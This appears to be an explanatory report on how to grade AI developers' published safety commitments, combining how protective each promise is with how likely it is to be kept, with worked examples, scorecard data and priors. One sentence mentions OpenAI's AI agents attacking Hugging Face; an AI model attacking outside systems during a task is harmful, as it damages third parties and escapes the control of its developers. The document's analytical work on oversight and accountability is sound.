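# Scoring AI Safety Commitments by How Protective They Are and How Likely They Are to Be Kept

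## What AI safety scorecards grade, and the two questions a grade must answer

An AI safety scorecard is a published comparison that grades AI developers against stated criteria. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have each published a policy on what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Outside groups grade these policies, sometimes together with other evidence about how the company behaves. Because the companies write the policies and can change them, a grader has to judge both how protective a promise is and how likely the company is to keep it. Existing scorecards handle the second judgment in quite different ways, or leave it out.

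### Safety frameworks and the Seoul summit

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that people can no longer control. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion of economic damage, and describes that threshold as somewhat arbitrary.

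Most frameworks work through capability thresholds. The developer picks a threat, such as a novice building a known biological weapon, and describes the level of ability at which a model would make that threat meaningfully worse. It then tests its models for that ability. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add protection, typically tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run) and restrictions on what users can get from it. If the protection isn't ready in time, the developer is supposed to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve frameworks, of which nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

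METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In the same month, the British and South Korean governments held the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), to which the UK government last added names in February 2025. The original signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris that February. They also accepted three broader aims: to manage the risks effectively, to be accountable for doing so, and to be suitably open about it with outsiders, including governments.

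The promise to publish a framework is easy to check, and twelve of the twenty signatories have published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify, since IBM only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no full framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

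Frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, and signatories must give their framework to the EU's AI Office.

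### What a commitment looks like

Only some of the sentences in a framework are commitments. A commitment is one statement of what the developer will do, precise enough that an outsider could tell whether the developer did it. A lot of framework text is not that precise. xAI's framework, for instance, describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". A company that says it "may" do something keeps its word whether or not it does it, so Stelling and colleagues give such language a lower score than a plain "we will".

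Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains a firm commitment to publish Risk Reports online, with some redactions. The reports must describe what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause harm, which protections are in place and how much risk remains overall. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that version 3.0, which introduced the requirement, promised a report every three to six months. This promise is unconditional. Outsiders can easily check whether a report came out on time, although judging its quality takes more work.

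The same policy also contains weaker statements. Anthropic says the safety goals in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap are "not hard commitments" and that it will grade its own progress on them. It also says it expects its protections against chemical and biological misuse to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the whole industry, but cannot guarantee this. A grader therefore has to sort the statements in a single document by how firm they are before scoring any of them, and two careful graders could sort a few differently.

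A conditional commitment applies only once a stated trigger occurs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two threshold levels, High and Critical, and Critical covers abilities that create a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm. If a model still in development reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to "require safeguards to sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development", whether or not it plans to release the model. This promise is much harder to check than a publishing schedule because OpenAI itself decides what "sufficiently" means and, as one reader pointed out in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. Under a strict reading of the definition above, the statement barely qualifies as a commitment.

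For more than sixteen months there was also no behaviour to check the commitment against, because no OpenAI model had reached the trigger. That changed on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The commitment came due while OpenAI was already working on a replacement. Graders of conditional commitments should expect this, since a company has most reason to reconsider a promise when the promise is about to restrict what it can do.

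### Who grades the developers

SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, assesses only the text of their frameworks and leaves out research papers and model cards (developers' reports on particular models). Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, compare each framework with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies it rates.

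The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. Besides frameworks, the index covers many other areas, including testing, harms that have already happened and the treatment of whistleblowers. FLI collects the evidence, partly by surveying the companies, and a panel of outside experts gives the grades.

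AI Lab Watch is a smaller project that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched in 2024. It too scores developers on many safety practices besides their frameworks.

The rubric from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, is a proposal for how to grade safety frameworks, not a scorecard. Alaga and colleagues wrote it for governments, researchers and civil society groups. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and the paper includes grades only for hypothetical frameworks.

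### Two questions

Alaga and colleagues sort most of their criteria under two headings, effectiveness (whether the framework would keep risks to an acceptable level if the company followed it) and adherence (whether the company will follow it). A third heading, assurance, covers whether outsiders can find out the answers to both. Effectiveness and adherence call for different evidence. To judge effectiveness, a grader studies the threats and the proposed protections, and could in principle do so without knowing which company wrote the framework. Judging adherence depends heavily on the company's staff, money, and incentives, and on who inside it can say no to a product team.

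More protective commitments may be less likely to be kept. Under feasibility, one of the adherence criteria, Alaga and colleagues ask whether the science needed to meet a commitment exists yet and whether anyone else has managed to do what it requires. Demanding commitments will often do badly on this criterion. A promise to secure a model against the best-resourced spies in the world would give a lot of protection, but a company may find it can't keep it. A promise to publish a document twice a year protects less and is far easier to deliver. This need not hold for every pair of commitments, but a scorecard that rewards ambition alone will tend to reward some promises that are unlikely to be kept.

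Stelling and colleagues assess frameworks "at face value" and acknowledge that they may overrate companies with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. Their example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. This method can also underrate companies that do more internally than they write down. FLI went further, concluding that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy" for actual practice. It found that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match those companies' commercial behavior and dealings with legislators.

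Putting a number on each question makes ways of scoring easier to compare. Stringency, scored here from 0 to 100, is how much protection a commitment would give if the developer kept it in full. Probability of fulfilment, from 0 to 1, is the chance that the developer fulfils the commitment by its deadline. For a conditional commitment, it is the chance that the developer acts once the trigger has occurred. Otherwise a company could look reliable just because the trigger had not yet occurred.

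A face-value score measures only a commitment's stringency, with the grader assuming that the developer will keep it. For a discounted score, the grader lowers that score to reflect how likely the developer is to keep the commitment, so a doubtful promise scores lower than a dependable one with the same wording.

Another term, easy to overlook, is the fallback, which is what the developer does instead if it breaks the commitment, and how much protection that gives. Suppose two companies each promise to hold back a dangerous model until outside testers have cleared it, and both release early. One has its own filters and monitoring running, while the other has no safeguards. The public is much safer in the first case, but a grader who counts every broken promise as zero protection will miss that difference.

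### Developer A and Developer B

In a hypothetical example, Developer A's commitment has a stringency of 90 and a 0.3 chance of being kept, while Developer B's has a stringency of 45 and a 0.8 chance of being kept. A's commitment might be to stop training any model past a certain threshold until an outside body approves, and B's might be to let outside testers examine each model before release, without giving them a veto.

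A grader who goes by the text ranks A first, with 90 to B's 45. Now suppose each company's chance of keeping its commitment is the share of comparable promises it has kept, which is three in ten for A and eight in ten for B. A grader who goes by that record ranks B first, also by a wide margin. The facts about the companies are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends entirely on which question the grader chose to answer.

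There are three designs for a score that takes account of both. The simplest to state is multiplication: the grader multiplies stringency by the probability of fulfilment and publishes the product as a discounted score. The grader could also keep the two apart and publish a grade for protection next to a credibility score, which is a separate grade for how far a developer can be expected to keep its commitments. (Alaga and colleagues use the word "credibility" differently, for how likely a framework is to work if the company does follow it.)

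The remaining design deducts points when a developer weakens or drops a commitment, above all when it does so without publishing a reason, which is called an unexplained revision. This requires a history of earlier versions, which the example of A and B lacks but which often exists for real developers. Anthropic, which changed its policy substantially in February 2026, has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and a grader can compare them.

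## Scoring how protective a commitment would be if kept

All three designs need a protection score, so the grader has to produce that first. The grader splits each framework into single commitments, fixes the criteria in advance, scores each item with a supporting passage and a reason, and then takes a weighted average. Stelling and colleagues did most of this for SaferAI. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and published their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Their study is worth copying in most respects, but their scores don't quite measure stringency. Anyone who plans to discount the scores for the chance that commitments won't be kept needs to know how they differ from a measure of stringency.

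### Choosing what to score

A workable rule is to score two parts of a framework separately if the company could keep one and break the other. A single score for the whole framework would hide the difference between, for example, publishing every report on time and failing to secure the models. Even one statement can contain more than one commitment. G42 commits to yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework, and also to asking outside experts for advice on its tests and safeguards. It could do the first and skip the second, so these are two commitments, although SaferAI credits both under one criterion.

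A threshold, by contrast, should be scored together with the response it triggers, as one conditional commitment, because neither protects people without the other. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had put numbers on its thresholds without specifying how crossing one would lead to safeguards. A grader who scored the threshold separately would reward xAI for precision, even though nothing definite has to happen when a model crosses it.

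SaferAI's researchers instead start with a criterion and look for text that meets it, so each score measures one company's performance on one criterion. The big advantage is that companies lose points for commitments they don't make. None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and all twelve score 0% on that criterion. A grader who only listed companies' promises would miss that gap. A fixed list of criteria also stops a company from gaining points by spreading one promise over several sentences.

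But some criteria don't describe anything a company can keep or break. For example, one of SaferAI's criteria is whether the company justifies leaving certain risks out of its framework. The document either includes that justification or doesn't, so the company has nothing to deliver later. It is probably best to use the criteria as a checklist, record under each one the commitments that earned the score, and then estimate how likely the company is to keep each of those commitments.

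### The criteria and the scale

SaferAI's criteria fall into four dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and which measurements would show that the risk exceeds that level. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who checks. Each criterion has a list of things a company's framework should contain. SaferAI deliberately set a high standard, taken from industries that have had decades to develop their practices, so low scores were to be expected.

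The scale has seven scores. They are closer together near the ends because telling a bare mention from no mention takes more precision than telling two middling answers apart.

| Score | How fully the framework addresses the criterion | A case where SaferAI gave this score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not at all | All twelve companies, on letting outside evaluators report freely |
| 10% | A bare mention with almost no detail | Google DeepMind, on how much risk it accepts: it refers to severe harm without defining it |
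| 25% | Partly, with sparse detail | Meta, on tracking risks outside its own models: it notes that money may become less of a barrier to misuse |
| 50% | Moderately, with important gaps | xAI, on how much risk it accepts: it gives figures for misuse and none for loss of control |
| 75% | Well, with minor gaps | Meta, on how much risk it accepts: it describes the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in each area |
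| 90% | Excellently, including unusual cases | G42, on external audits and advice |
| 100% | To the highest possible standard | Anthropic, on how often it tests: it ties testing to fixed intervals and to increases in computing power |

This leaves a lot of room for judgment, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable graders may disagree about where to draw the line between 25% and 50%. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and a second scored governance. Two others then checked all the scores for sound reasoning and consistency between companies, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. That should catch careless mistakes, though reviewers who can see the first score may be swayed by it. A new scorecard could have two people score a sample separately and publish how often they agree. The published reasons for each score probably help more, since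 a reader who finds Meta's 75% too generous can look up the passage and change the number.

In its first ratings, in 2024, SaferAI also counted research papers and model cards. It dropped them partly because companies that publish more would have an advantage, and partly because a paper may describe something the company did only once. Anthropic described in 2022 how it let testers attack its models without a fixed list of things to look for, and a grader can't tell from that paper whether it still does so. The narrower scope is right for scoring stringency, because a company's past conduct is evidence about whether it will keep a promise and so belongs in the probability of fulfilment.

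### Weights, averages and results

The four dimensions count equally, but the weights inside each one are hard to read because they are nested. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists criteria with SaferAI's numbering and gives their weights. For example, consulting the public or regulators counts for half of an item on how the company decides what risk to accept. That item counts for 20% of its section, so consultation counts for 10% of the section.

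The same arithmetic gives a more surprising result for capability thresholds, which are central to most frameworks. The criteria on these thresholds carry 30% of a section that carries 65% of its dimension. If the dimension is a quarter of the total, as in SaferAI's study, they make up about 5% of the overall score. That may be defensible, but few readers would guess it from the overall score alone. Anyone building a grade should multiply out the weights and publish each criterion's share of the total.

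A company can sometimes reach the same goal in two ways, such as testing its models thoroughly itself or having outsiders do so. SaferAI can then use the higher of the two scores, so that the company doesn't lose points for choosing one good method over the other.

In the March 2026 version of the study, Anthropic comes first with 34%, closely followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere is last with 8%, and the median is 18%. These are the results for seven of the twelve companies:

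| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
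| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |

Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, not to the February 2026 rewrite. GovAI explains that the earlier versions included a commitment to pause if the required protections weren't ready in time.

The frameworks contain few numbers. No company scores above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and none defines acceptable risk as severity multiplied by probability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found in July 2026 that even the fuller frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

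Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the highest score among the twelve companies on every criterion, with the usual weights. The March 2026 version gives a ceiling of 51%. Another version gives 54%, which matches the average of its ceilings for the four dimensions, so anyone quoting the figure should name the version. With either figure, a company with the median score could almost triple its score by adopting its competitors' best practices. The ceiling is a useful second measure because it separates practices that no company has adopted from those that a particular company has left out.

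However, an average can hide a missing step. xAI scores 22% for identifying risks and 5% for treating them. Recognising a danger protects nobody if the company has no plan for dealing with it, but it still raises the average. A grader could instead score each threat separately and cap the score at the weakest step between spotting the danger and containing it, though a single mistaken judgment about that step would then lower the whole score.

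### A described process and a good process

SaferAI measures how fully a company describes a process, which is different from stringency, or how much the process would protect the public. The researchers acknowledge that they check whether a framework contains processes without assessing whether the company has designed them well.

Suppose two companies each promise strict safeguards once a model gives untrained people too much help building a biological weapon. Both measure this in a trial where one group uses the model and another uses only the internet. The first company acts if the model raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, and the second acts at 60. Both thresholds have a number, an explanation and a response, so both could score 90% for how well they are defined. But the second company could release a model that raised the success rate by 50 points without adding any safeguards.

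Meta may be a real case of this. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with the only thresholds based on outcomes (the harm a model could lead to), but judged that Meta had set the trigger for action too high. SaferAI gave Meta 27% for risk analysis and evaluation, one point behind top-scoring OpenAI, and 50% for its verbal description of thresholds, as much as any company received. But Stelling and colleagues noted that Meta promises to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A danger that other tools also create might therefore not count.

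Audits have the same weakness. A company can commit to an outside audit, earn most of the points, and then hire an auditor who lacks the expertise or independence to find problems.

To turn a score like SaferAI's into a stringency score, a grader must also judge quality. For a threshold, this means estimating how much of the expected harm would come from models that reach it. If the grader thinks that share is 80% for the first company's threshold and 30% for the second's, the commitments get stringency scores of 80 and 30, assuming the safeguards work perfectly. These percentages are rough guesses. Stelling and colleagues point out that judging quality properly would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work. But when companies state their thresholds precisely, an outsider can at least tell which one is stricter. If a company only refers to "meaningful uplift", the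 grader should assume a lenient reading, because the company will interpret the phrase itself.

The study's other main limit is that it takes policies at face value, so it can miss protection that a company provides but never wrote down. SaferAI gave Anthropic 50% for defining its protections against misuse because the policy described the stricter tier, ASL-3, only in broad terms. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and has developed classifiers that screen its models' inputs and outputs. Stelling and colleagues reply that companies should document such practices publicly, because outsiders can only hold them to what they have written down.

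For a stringency score, taking the text at face value is still right, and doubts about delivery belong in the probability of fulfilment.

### Counting hedged wording once

SaferAI gives lower scores to commitments that say "may", which is sensible in a grade based on text alone. But if someone then discounts that grade because the commitment might not be kept, the same word can lower the score twice.

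Suppose a company promises that an outside laboratory will test every model before release, and a grader gives this promise a stringency of 100. Another company writes that it "may" arrange such a test, and in practice would do so half the time. On average the public gets half the protection, so the second commitment is worth 50. But a grader might count the word "may" twice, first by halving the stringency and then by putting the likelihood of the test at 0.5. The score would then be 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25.

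Graders can easily mix likelihood into the stringency score when a promise is hedged, because it isn't obvious what keeping such a promise means. Strictly speaking, a commitment that says a company "may" do something guarantees no protection, so its stringency is 0. A grader who gives it 50 is guessing how likely the company is to act and including that guess in the stringency score.

The overlap is hard to remove from SaferAI's published scores because the deduction for hedging has no fixed size. OpenAI gets 50% for its policy on stopping because it commits to halting development at its Critical level but doesn't address withdrawing models already in use. xAI, which writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are serious enough, also gets 50%. A later grader can't tell from the numbers alone how much either company lost because of its wording. A scorecard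 meant for discounting should record the deduction for hedging separately.

Each feature of a commitment counts toward only one score, stringency or probability. A feature belongs in stringency if removing it would change what counts as breaking the commitment, and in probability if removing it would change only the odds that the company follows through. Words such as "may" and "where appropriate", undefined standards such as "sufficiently", and the lack of a deadline all count toward stringency. Staffing, money, commercial pressure and past record count toward probability.

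The grader then estimates the probability as if the sentence said "we will". If the company keeps 80% of its firm promises, the hedged promise scores 50 × 0.8 = 40. A grader who counted the "may" again at this step would halve the score a second time, to 20. Ideally, one person would score the original text without knowing which company wrote it, and another would estimate the probability from the firm version and the company's record.

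Keeping the hedge in stringency avoids two errors when the scorecard publishes protection and credibility separately. If the grader instead put all the hedging into the probability, with a stringency of 100 and a probability of 0.4, the product would be the same, but a company with vague text would get full marks for protection and look unreliable for not doing something it never promised. Halving is only an example, and the right size for the deduction is an open question. The best evidence would be a count of how often companies do what they say they may do.

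### Competitor clauses, goals and governance

Some companies reserve the right to do less if their competitors do less. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider how much risk their models add compared with competitors' models. Some newer policies go further and make action depend on what competitors do, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. In the policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had already reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards.

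A clause that lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model with weak ones means that doing so doesn't break the promise, so the clause should count toward the stringency score. Suppose full safeguards score 80, the lowered ones score 40, and there is a 50% chance that a competitor releases such a model. The stringency score is then 60. If the company does what the commitment requires 80% of the time in either situation, the discounted score is 48.

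The rule of deleting a clause before estimating the probability needs an exception for clauses that release the company after a stated event. The grader keeps such a clause in the sentence and estimates the chance that the company does what it still owes, both if the event happens and if it doesn't. If the grader deleted the clause here, the question would be whether the company would maintain full safeguards whatever its competitors did. A sensible person might answer 0.5 because a careless competitor would put the company under pressure. The score would then be 60 × 0.5 = 30, with the competitor lowering both numbers.

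These clauses can reasonably be defended because one more company's safeguards prevent less harm if a dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere. GovAI also considers it often appropriate to measure the risk that a model adds. In that case, the drop from 80 to 40 may be too steep, since the grader should deduct only the protection that people lose. But if several companies have such clauses, one careless release could loosen all their safeguards at once, and a grader who scores each company separately will miss this.

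The rule works less well for goals labelled as aspirations, like those in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Missing such a goal doesn't break a promise, so the label belongs in stringency, and on a strict reading the goal scores 0. That seems harsh for a goal the company will probably reach. Halving the stringency, as with "may", would bring back the double counting, because a company often calls something a goal when it is hard to achieve, and that difficulty also lowers the estimated chance of success. It is cleaner to leave goals out of the average and list them beside it, each with a forecast of whether the company will reach it. Anthropic's promise to grade its own progress, however, is an ordinary commitment to report and can have a modest score of its own.

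A grader can also count whole criteria twice, once in the stringency score and again in the probability that the company keeps its commitments. Many of SaferAI's governance criteria, such as internal audits and protection for staff who report violations, protect the public mainly by making the company more likely to keep its other promises. They are double-counted if the grader leaves them in the stringency score and also cites them as a reason to trust the company. Moving the entire governance dimension to the probability estimate would be too crude, because some of it, like sharing information about risks with governments, can also protect people directly. It would also change the order at the top, since averaging the three remaining dimensions puts OpenAI (33%) ahead of Anthropic (29%) and drops G42 from third place to fifth.

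## Estimating the probability that a commitment will be kept

To estimate the probability that a commitment will be kept, a grader can start from how often AI companies have kept similar promises, then adjust for the developer's own record and for how much harder this promise is to keep than the earlier ones. The estimate will usually be a wide range, because few safety commitments have come due so far, many of those were easy to keep, and outsiders often can't tell whether a company kept them. Counting past cases also takes care, because it isn't always clear what qualifies as keeping a promise.

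### Defining the event

Before looking at what a company did, the grader should write down what it promised to do, by what date, who judges the outcome, and how much credit partial delivery earns. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether companies have kept them. The grader has to fill in whatever the company left out, and it is better to do this before knowing which interpretation would help or hurt the company.

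Whether a commitment counts as kept can depend on its deadline. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. This broke the commitment if the results were due on release day, but with no deadline xAI could never break it, since it could always publish later. Release day is the sensible choice because people need the results when they start using the model. A card published later could still earn partial credit.

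Some promises have no fixed deadline. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) looks at eight commitments that 15 leading AI companies made to the US government in 2023, on testing models before release, securing them and earning public trust. The companies said they would follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. A grader can only check such a promise at intervals, for example once a year, and should not count three years of the same behaviour as three independent pieces of evidence.

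The grader also has to decide which version of the text counts. In September 2023 Anthropic promised that by the time it reached its ASL-3 tier of safeguards, it would define the next, stricter tier, ASL-4. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force didn't publicly define ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the tiers worked. It later added that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to a threshold, and the 2025 policy didn't describe those in detail.

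Anthropic partly kept this commitment as worded in the 2023 text, but the 2025 text no longer contained it. A forecast should stick to the wording in force on the day the grader makes it, because otherwise a company could turn any failure into a success by editing the document.

The easiest way to score a partly kept promise is to split it into parts and judge each one. If it can't be split, a scale of 1 for kept, 0.5 for partly kept and 0 for broken will do. Ideally, two people with no ties to the company judge each case independently.

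### The embedded-evaluator pledge

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Details had emerged that summer of how OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

For a first check in early December, a grader could define the event as at least one outside organisation having staff who work inside the company, with access close to that of an employee doing similar work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view, from October, that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

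Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The details below about Anthropic's arrangement come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The details about OpenAI's agreements come from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

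| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees, with company laptops and office space | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access to systems | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, data and documents for each assessor's task, without the internal messaging system |
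| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Apollo can talk to pre-approved staff and must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A separate, narrower task for each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions that METR may publicly question | Terms differ: Apollo will publish two reports, while Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

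On this definition, Anthropic had kept its pledge by early December. METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, with narrow exceptions. However, most of the public detail comes from Anthropic's announcement, and Anthropic's other evaluators have much less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

On 5 November METR published a report on how fast Anthropic is developing AI, based on internal data and staff interviews. The report shouldn't count towards Anthropic's embedded-evaluator commitment, because the work began well before that commitment and is separate from it, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

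OpenAI has partly kept its pledge. Outsiders are getting meaningful access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. But Apollo's assessment lasts four months and Transluce's first one lasts six weeks, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi concludes that the access is nothing like an employee's, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the program a retreat from Altman's commitment. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

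A stricter grader could score OpenAI's pledge as broken, since employee-level access was its main point. It seems fairer to record 0.5 for now and check again in spring 2027, when Apollo's assessment should have ended and Transluce's planned second one may have started.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the same program also supports its separate commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi thinks the program plausibly satisfies the accord. One program can therefore fulfill a modest promise but fall short of an ambitious one, and a grader who hasn't decided beforehand which wording to score may score the easier promise.

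### Base rates

A base rate is the share of comparable commitments that companies have kept. The clearest one comes from the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. Twelve of the twenty signatories have published one, so the rate is 60%. Excluding IBM and Samsung, the two unclear cases, raises it to 67% (twelve of eighteen), and counting both as having kept the promise raises it to 70% (fourteen of twenty).

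This rate probably overstates how often companies keep their promises, because it ignores whether the original signatories met the Paris deadline. It also measures only whether a company published a document, which is much easier than delaying a product.

The White House commitments provide a nominally much larger sample of 120 cases (eight commitments from each of 15 companies). However, the first seven companies signed a version that covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. A company that never built such a model had little to do, so counting it as a success would inflate the base rate. A grader should also be careful about converting a percentage score from this kind of study into a probability. A company could score 60% by fully keeping six of ten promises, or by doing 60% of what each one required, in which case it would have kept none of them in full.

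Lists of well-known cases are even less reliable as base rates, because a base rate should include every commitment of a given kind, even those nobody wrote about. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes a public exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, gave competing lists of what the company had done. Calvin's included $500 billion in computing deals and the 2026 policy rewrite, which dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Amodei's included support for California's Senate Bill 53, aggressive filtering against biological misuse and the delay of a model called Mythos. Both lists give some evidence of the company's priorities, but most of the items aren't promises that it made and then kept or broke.

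Because there is so little evidence, about 0.5 is a reasonable starting estimate for a typical commitment. The estimate should be higher for promises to publish something and lower for promises that would delay a product.

### Turning a thin record into a number

If a developer has kept three of the four commitments that came due, its raw success rate is 0.75. But four cases are very few, and one different outcome would move the rate to 0.5 or 1. The usual remedy is to add a prior, which represents what the grader believed before looking at this developer. The grader acts as if the record already contained some typical commitments. With a prior worth ten commitments, half of them kept, the estimate is

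(5 + 3) / (10 + 4) = 0.57.

The same formula can count a partly kept commitment as half. If the fourth commitment had been partly kept instead of broken, the developer would get 3.5 rather than 3, and the estimate would rise to 0.61.

With only four real cases, the prior does most of the work. The same record gives quite different answers depending on where the grader starts:

| Prior | Estimate after three of four kept |
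|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Two commitments, one kept | 0.67 |
| Ten commitments, three kept | 0.43 |
| Ten commitments, five kept | 0.57 |
| Ten commitments, seven kept | 0.71 |
| Forty commitments, twenty kept | 0.52 |

The prior matters much less when the record is long. If the developer had kept thirty of forty commitments, the three priors worth ten commitments would give probabilities of 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74.

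A prior can also change which developer ranks first. Suppose the records of Developers A and B cover just ten promises each. A prior equivalent to five kept promises out of ten raises A's estimate from 0.3 to 0.4 and lowers B's from 0.8 to 0.65. When the grader multiplies these estimates by stringency, A again scores higher than B.

The grader should publish a range as well as the single number. The formula gives the average of a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. For the estimate of 0.57, the middle 90% of that distribution runs from 0.36 to 0.78. This range still assumes that the prior is right. Someone who considers any prior from 0.3 to 0.7 fair has to report a range of about 0.22 to 0.89. Four cases can't support a much narrower range, which is a problem for anyone who wants to publish a ranking.

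### Cheap promises and costly ones

The formula is wrong to treat all past commitments as equally informative. A company that publishes every report on time may still be unwilling to hold back a profitable model for six months.

Suppose that half of developers are reliable and half are unreliable. Reliable developers keep 95% of promises that are easy to keep and 80% of those that are hard to keep. Unreliable developers keep 90% of easy promises, because breaking them would be embarrassing and gain them little, but only 20% of hard ones. Before seeing a developer's record, the grader therefore estimates a 50% chance that it will keep a hard promise.

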